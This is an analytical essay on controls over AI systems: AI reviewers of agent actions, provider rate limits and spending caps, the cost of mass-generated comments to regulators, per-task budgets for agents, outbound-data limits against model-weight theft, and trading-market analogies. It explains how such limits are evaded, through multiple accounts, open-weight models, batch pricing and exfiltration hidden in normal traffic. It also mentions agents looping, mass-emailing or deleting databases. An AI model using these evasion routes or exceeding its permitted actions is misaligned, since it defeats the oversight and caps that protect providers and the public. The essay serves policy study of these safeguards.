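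The other objection is about accountability. If an AI reviewer lets an agent delete a customer's records, someone has to explain what happened, compensate the customer and prevent a repeat. An employee who approves commands without reading them can be blamed afterwards but doesn't prevent the harm. It would be better to make one person responsible for setting the reviewer's rules, testing it regularly with planted dangerous commands, and stopping the agents when the reviewer fails. That person needs practice. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that people who rarely have to intervene lose the ability to do it well, which is a reason for humans to keep doing some routine review even where AI is more accurate.

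AI review can therefore replace human approval for most actions that a company can undo, and the number of such actions need not be limited to what people can read. It is a weaker safeguard for actions that nobody can undo. Trębacz and colleagues caution that their reviewer does not guarantee security, and Anthropic says its own does not replace careful human review of critical systems. For irreversible actions, technical caps on what an agent may do can limit the damage from a mistake that every reviewer misses. Anthropic already uses a simple limit of this kind in Claude Code, which goes back to asking the user for approval after the reviewer has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in one session.

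## Rate limits and compute caps on AI systems

Companies that sell access to AI models already limit how much each customer can use them. But limits high enough for customers' ordinary work may also allow harmful volumes of output, since writing 20,000 letters takes no more computation than a small software firm may use in a day.

### How a provider counts use

OpenAI and Anthropic measure use in tokens, the pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A token is about three-quarters of an English word. Anthropic's *Rate limits* explains that the company controls the pace of use with a standard method called the token bucket. The name is confusing, because the "tokens" in the bucket are only permits, which can stand for requests as well as for pieces of text. With a limit of 60 requests a minute, the method could work like this:

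1. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to 60 permits and starts full.
2. The system adds one permit a second, but never more than the bucket can hold.
3. Each request uses up one permit.
4. If the bucket is empty, the system refuses the request and the customer has to try again later.

A customer who has been idle for a minute can send 60 requests at once, and one a second after that. In general,

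requests in *t* seconds ≤ *B* + *r* × *t*

where *B* is the number of permits the bucket can hold and *r* is the number added each second. The size of the bucket matters for a burst but hardly at all over a day, when the refills add up to 86,400 permits.

A simpler rule would allow 60 requests in each calendar minute. A customer could then send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 in the first second of the next, for a total of 120 in two seconds. The bucket would let through about 62 in the same time. Providers can smooth traffic further by making the bucket smaller. Anthropic warns that it might enforce 60 requests a minute as one a second, equivalent to a bucket that holds one permit.

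Anthropic sets separate limits on requests, input tokens and output tokens per minute. OpenAI also limits requests and tokens, in some cases per day. A customer has to stop on reaching any one of these limits. In an example from OpenAI's *Rate limits*, a customer allowed 20 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute reaches the limit after 20 short requests, with most of the tokens unused.

Anthropic does not count input that its system has stored from an earlier request toward a customer's rate limit. A customer with a limit of two million input tokens a minute can therefore process ten million if 80% of them are stored. An advocacy campaign that attached the same long briefing to every request would use little of its limit on the briefing.

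Both companies sort customers into tiers, which also cap monthly spending. OpenAI's tiers depend on how much credit a customer has bought in total:

| OpenAI tier | Total credit purchases | Monthly usage limit | Tokens per minute, larger models | Tokens per minute, Luna (the cheapest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build | $5 | $500 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Launch | $100 | $5,000 | 4 million | 10 million |
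| Grow | $500 | $200,000 | 40 million | 180 million |

Anthropic's three standard tiers have monthly spending caps of $500, $1,000 and $200,000, and larger customers negotiate their own terms. Once a customer reaches its cap, further requests fail until the next month unless Anthropic grants a higher limit.

### Sharing capacity and preventing abuse

OpenAI gives three reasons for its limits: to prevent abuse, to give customers fair access and to manage the total load on its servers. The last two are about sharing capacity, since a customer who occupied every chip would make the others wait, however worthwhile that customer's requests were. OpenAI also asks customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by no more than 50% every 15 minutes. This rule limits how suddenly the load changes but not how large it becomes, and a customer following it could go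 from one million to 40 million tokens a minute in a little over two hours.

Even the abuse that OpenAI describes is mainly abuse of its own service. Its example is a malicious customer who floods the API to overload it. A customer who generates 20,000 letters at a steady pace and then sends them to an air-quality agency does not overload OpenAI's servers.

Anthropic may put new customers on a lower "Evaluation" tier, partly to prevent fraud and abuse, and raises their limits automatically as they build up a history of use. This gives the company some time to notice a suspicious customer. But a record of regular use doesn't show what happens to the text afterwards.

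OpenAI's advice to companies that build products on its models comes closer to protecting outsiders. It suggests that they cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly use, and consider allowing bulk processing and automated social media posting only for trusted customers. The companies would have to set these limits themselves, because OpenAI's own limits apply to a whole organisation or project, not to individual users. A company that makes its money by sending letters in bulk has little reason to follow the advice.

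A rate limit meant to share capacity should rise when the provider adds chips or the customer needs more, and OpenAI and Anthropic do raise theirs for established customers. But if the limit is meant to protect recipients of AI output, it should depend on how much they can review, regardless of the provider's capacity.

### What a flood of comments costs

Writing comments now costs so little that a spending cap rarely gets in the way. If a comment takes 250 tokens, or about 190 words, the 20,000 emails to the Southern California regulator would take five million tokens and the FCC's 22 million comments would take 5.5 billion. Anthropic's *Pricing* and price lists from OpenAI in November 2026 give these costs for the output:

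| Models | Price per million output tokens | 20,000 comments | 22 million comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.50 | $2.50 | $2,750 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $10 | $50 | $55,000 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $200 | $220,000 |

These figures assume the model writes without first reasoning at length, which would use more tokens. Instructions as long as the comments would add a fifth to each cost. But Anthropic charges half price for work it can do later in a batch. Its lowest standard tier accepts batches of up to 100,000 requests, so all 20,000 comments could go in one batch for $1.25.

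At the lowest price, generating a comment with a language model costs about an eightieth of a cent, while the broadband industry paid about 50 cents for each of its fake comments in 2017. But a language model doesn't supply real names or consent, so an honest campaign still has its main expense, which is finding people who agree.

The price has also been falling fast. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reported in July that OpenAI had cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its cheapest model at the time, by about 80% to $1.20 per million output tokens. Generating 22 million comments would have cost about $33,000 before the cut and $6,600 after it. With OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Luna, it would cost $2,750.

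A rate limit adds only a short delay. At a million tokens a minute, the 20,000 comments take five minutes to write and the 22 million take 5,500 minutes, or just under four days, while most comment periods last weeks. The software that OpenAI gives developers can also wait and resend a refused request automatically. By comparison, the same 20,000 comments would have taken 40 hours under the limit Regulations.gov set for each key, if each comment needed its own request.

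A customer held to a monthly spending cap of $500 would need six months to produce 22 million comments with the cheapest model. But OpenAI automatically moves customers to higher tiers as they buy credit, and a customer would qualify for the Grow tier after buying $500 in total, which pays for less than a fifth of the comments. That tier allows 30,000 requests a minute to Luna, so producing all 22 million at one comment per request would take about 12 hours.

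Caps low enough to stop such campaigns would also interrupt the work of ordinary customers who use similar amounts. Anthropic's pricing page describes a one-hour coding session that produces 15,000 output tokens. The five million tokens needed for the 20,000 letters equal 333 such sessions, or about one working day for 42 developers.

A compute cap can keep one customer from using up other customers' share of the servers, and it can stop someone on a small budget from producing tens of millions of letters overnight. It can't prevent a campaign large enough to overwhelm a local agency, because the text for one costs only a few dollars. A cap also applies in the same way to 20,000 letters sent to one agency and to 20,000 people's separate complaints to their landlords.

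### Many accounts and models without a provider

A customer can also divide the work among several accounts. At a million tokens a minute each, ten accounts could produce 22 million comments in about nine hours, and 100 accounts could do it in under an hour. OpenAI's Build tier requires $5 in credit per account, which the customer can spend on the comments. Lower limits for new customers slow this down, but someone who plans ahead can open the accounts early and use them a little every day.

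Identity binding would make it harder for one company to hold 100 accounts, but it would also require every student and hobbyist to prove who they are, to prevent a kind of misuse that costs the provider nothing. Customers who objected could switch to an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the numbers that make up the trained model so that anyone can run it on their own computer, where no provider counts the output.

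Open-weight models are not far behind. In October 2026, *Data Insights*, from the research group Epoch AI, put the gap at six to seven months for cybersecurity skills. The gap matters even less for letters to a regulator, because a much older model can write those well enough.

Running a model at home does limit the speed. If a laptop produces 50 tokens a second, it needs about 28 hours to write 20,000 comments and three and a half years to write 22 million. One person with one laptop could therefore match the Southern California campaign but not the FCC docket. A group with 100 laptops could write 22 million in under two weeks.

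Laws that mention computing power do not limit a model's output, because their thresholds apply to the total computation used to train it. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and California's SB 53 uses a threshold of 10²⁶ to define the models it covers. A company that crosses a threshold doesn't have to stop, but it takes on duties such as assessing the model's risks or publishing a safety framework.

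Writing text takes so little computation that a threshold of this size could not restrict it in any case. A model performs roughly two operations per token for each parameter (an adjustable number in the model) that it uses. A small model that uses ten billion parameters would need

5.5 × 10⁹ tokens × 2 × 10¹⁰ operations = 1.1 × 10²⁰ operations

to write the FCC's 22 million comments. That is about one 90,000th of the EU threshold. The thresholds are meant to identify the most capable models, and a weak model can write any number of letters.

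### Budgets for agents

Caps work better on long agent runs because these need much more computation. Anthropic's one-hour coding session costs 58 cents. A monthly cap of $1,000 would allow about 1,700 hours of such work, or eight million short comments from the cheapest model. A cap can therefore limit an agent that keeps trying new approaches for weeks, even if it hardly affects letter writing.

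A company that runs an agent can set a tighter limit than the provider's. OpenAI lets customers set a hard monthly spending limit for a project, and Anthropic lets them limit spending for a workspace. Suppose a developer expects a task to take an hour and gives the agent a $2 budget. If the agent gets stuck in a loop overnight, it reaches that limit after about three and a half hours. With only a $500 monthly cap, 1,000 agents stuck in the same way would use up the full amount in 52 minutes. Monthly limits are therefore too coarse to contain a single runaway task, and a company needs its own software to track a budget for each task.

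Evasion is also less of a problem here, because the company wants the limit to work and an agent can't open a second account unless someone has given it the means to pay. The main drawback is for people with unusually long tasks, whose agent may stop just before it finishes.

A compute cap does not limit what an agent does with the compute it has. An agent can use a few hundred tokens to write a ten-line program that sends a million emails, and running the program uses no tokens. It can also delete a database with a single command. A company can prevent the mass emailing by limiting how many emails the agent's tools can send. But it has to deny the agent permission to delete the database, because even a limit of one deletion a day would allow the harm.

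Providers will probably be able to offer every customer more computation in the coming years. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Epoch AI, November 2026) that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the computing capacity of AI chips grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI expects the pace to slow. If providers raised each customer's limit 4.6-fold each year, the four-day delay for 22 million comments would shrink to 20 hours after one year and about four hours after two.

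Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimate that the hardware produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents with today's most capable models, or billions with cheaper ones. They base this on projected shipments of the memory that AI chips need, and note that slow construction of data centres could delay it. The number of people who can check the agents' output will not grow nearly as fast. If 100 million agents each took 1,000 actions a day and a person could carefully check 50 a day, checking everything would take two billion people. Li and Bye also ask whether there will be enough work for so many agents, so some of the capacity may go unused.

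A shortage of chips would not protect recipients from large volumes of AI text either. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* argues that if present trends continue, demand will soon exceed supply, especially for agents that keep a lot of text in memory. The best models would then become more expensive and everyday users would move to smaller ones, but someone using AI to write form letters would already be using the smallest.

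### Data leaving a laboratory

Limiting the flow of data works well against the theft of very large files, such as model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or usage limits. In May 2025 Anthropic restricted how fast data can leave the secure systems that hold its weights, as one of more than 100 security controls. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* explains that the large size of the weights helps defenders, because a theft should show up as unusual traffic that security systems can block.

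The time a thief needs is the size of the file divided by the rate at which data can leave. Anthropic doesn't give the size of its models or the limit it uses, but the effect is easy to see with a file of one terabyte:

| Maximum outbound rate | Time to copy one terabyte | Time to send 22 million comments |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 17 minutes | 22 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 6 hours |
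| 100 kilobytes per second | 116 days | 2.5 days |

At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a terabyte of model weights takes about 12 days, so security staff have that long to notice the theft. The limit hardly affects legitimate users, who rarely need to move the whole model out. But it does little to restrict the volume of text, since the system can still send a thousand comments every second at about a kilobyte each.

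Even so, some useful data has to leave, and a thief can hide stolen data in that traffic. If normal traffic were ten megabytes a second and the thief used 1% of it, the copy would take 116 days and might not stand out on any single day. The defender would need to track the total sent to each destination over months as well as the rate. The limit also doesn't stop an employee from copying a short file that describes how to train the model.

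In 2025 Anthropic called the controls preliminary, but expected the limits eventually to become low enough that even an attacker who had otherwise broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights undetected. It also reported that setting the limits had a side benefit, because staff had to find out what data was leaving and why. Anthropic does not report that the controls have stopped a theft, so the case for them still rests mainly on the arithmetic.

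### Automatic limits in stock trading

Stock markets have longer experience with software that acts faster than people can check. On August 1, 2012, two coding errors caused computers at Knight Capital, a US brokerage, to flood the market with orders. Courthouse News reports that Knight sent more than four million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders. It traded 397 million shares, acquired several billion dollars' worth of unwanted stock positions, and lost more than $460 million.

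Knight's computers sent the orders in the first 45 minutes of trading, at an average of nearly 1,500 a second. If the losses built up evenly, each minute cost about $10 million. A broker may need to split one customer's order into many smaller ones, but even a generous limit of 100 market orders per customer order would have stopped the computers at 21,200 orders. They would have reached that number in about 14 seconds and lost roughly $2.4 million.

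This harm came largely from volume. A single mistaken order of ordinary size would have cost Knight very little, and no trader could have reviewed 1,500 orders a second. According to Compliance Week, a system at Knight had sent staff 97 emails about a related error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them immediately. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts. OpenAI's customers can set a spending alert, which similarly notifies them while requests continue, or a hard limit, which stops the requests.

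US rules already required automatic limits at the time. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, had adopted its market access rule in 2010. The rule requires brokers that trade directly on an exchange, or give customers access to one, to have controls that limit their financial exposure (*Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access*, Federal Register, 2010). These controls must be reasonably designed to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds, for each customer and for the broker as a whole (Code of Federal Regulations, 2011).

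Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle charges that it had broken the rule. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight's trading loss was 38 times as large as the penalty, so it had a strong financial reason to install better controls even without the rule, but it failed to do so. That is a good argument for making such limits compulsory, especially where the harm would fall on others.

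A rule requiring limits does not ensure that firms set sensible ones. According to FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, still finds firms that set unreasonable capital thresholds or leave some types of order out of their checks. A $10 billion threshold would satisfy a checklist but would not have stopped Knight's orders. We also can't tell from the Knight case how many accidents the rule has prevented, because orders blocked by a broker's software never reach the market.

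The market access rule has two advantages over a cap on AI tokens. It limits the money at risk, which is close to the harm, whereas the number of tokens is a poor guide to what the text will do. It is also hard to avoid, because traders need a broker or direct membership to reach an exchange, while anyone can send a letter without an AI provider's permission. The nearest equivalent for AI agents would be a limit in the payment service, email system or database through which the agent acts.

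Limits on the number of messages have had more mixed results in trading. In 2012 Canada's market regulator began charging brokers for every order, cancellation and trade. In *Do Retail Traders Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, the economists Malinova, Park and Riordan found that message traffic from algorithms fell by 30% after the change, while the gap between buying and selling prices widened by 9%. Much of the traffic had come from firms that continually offer to buy and sell, and update their offers whenever prices move. When each update costs money, these firms update less often and set their buying and selling prices further apart in case their offers are out of date, and other investors pay the difference.

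The Oslo Stock Exchange introduced a narrower charge in the same year. It applied only to traders who sent more than 70 orders for each one that led to a trade, and orders that stayed open for at least a second did not count. In *Throttling hyperactive robots*, Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard found that traders sent fewer orders per trade and that the market worked about as well as before, probably in part because the exchange exempted the orders other investors could use. An online service that charges AI agents for each action could similarly let them read pages for free and charge only for messages that a person has to open.
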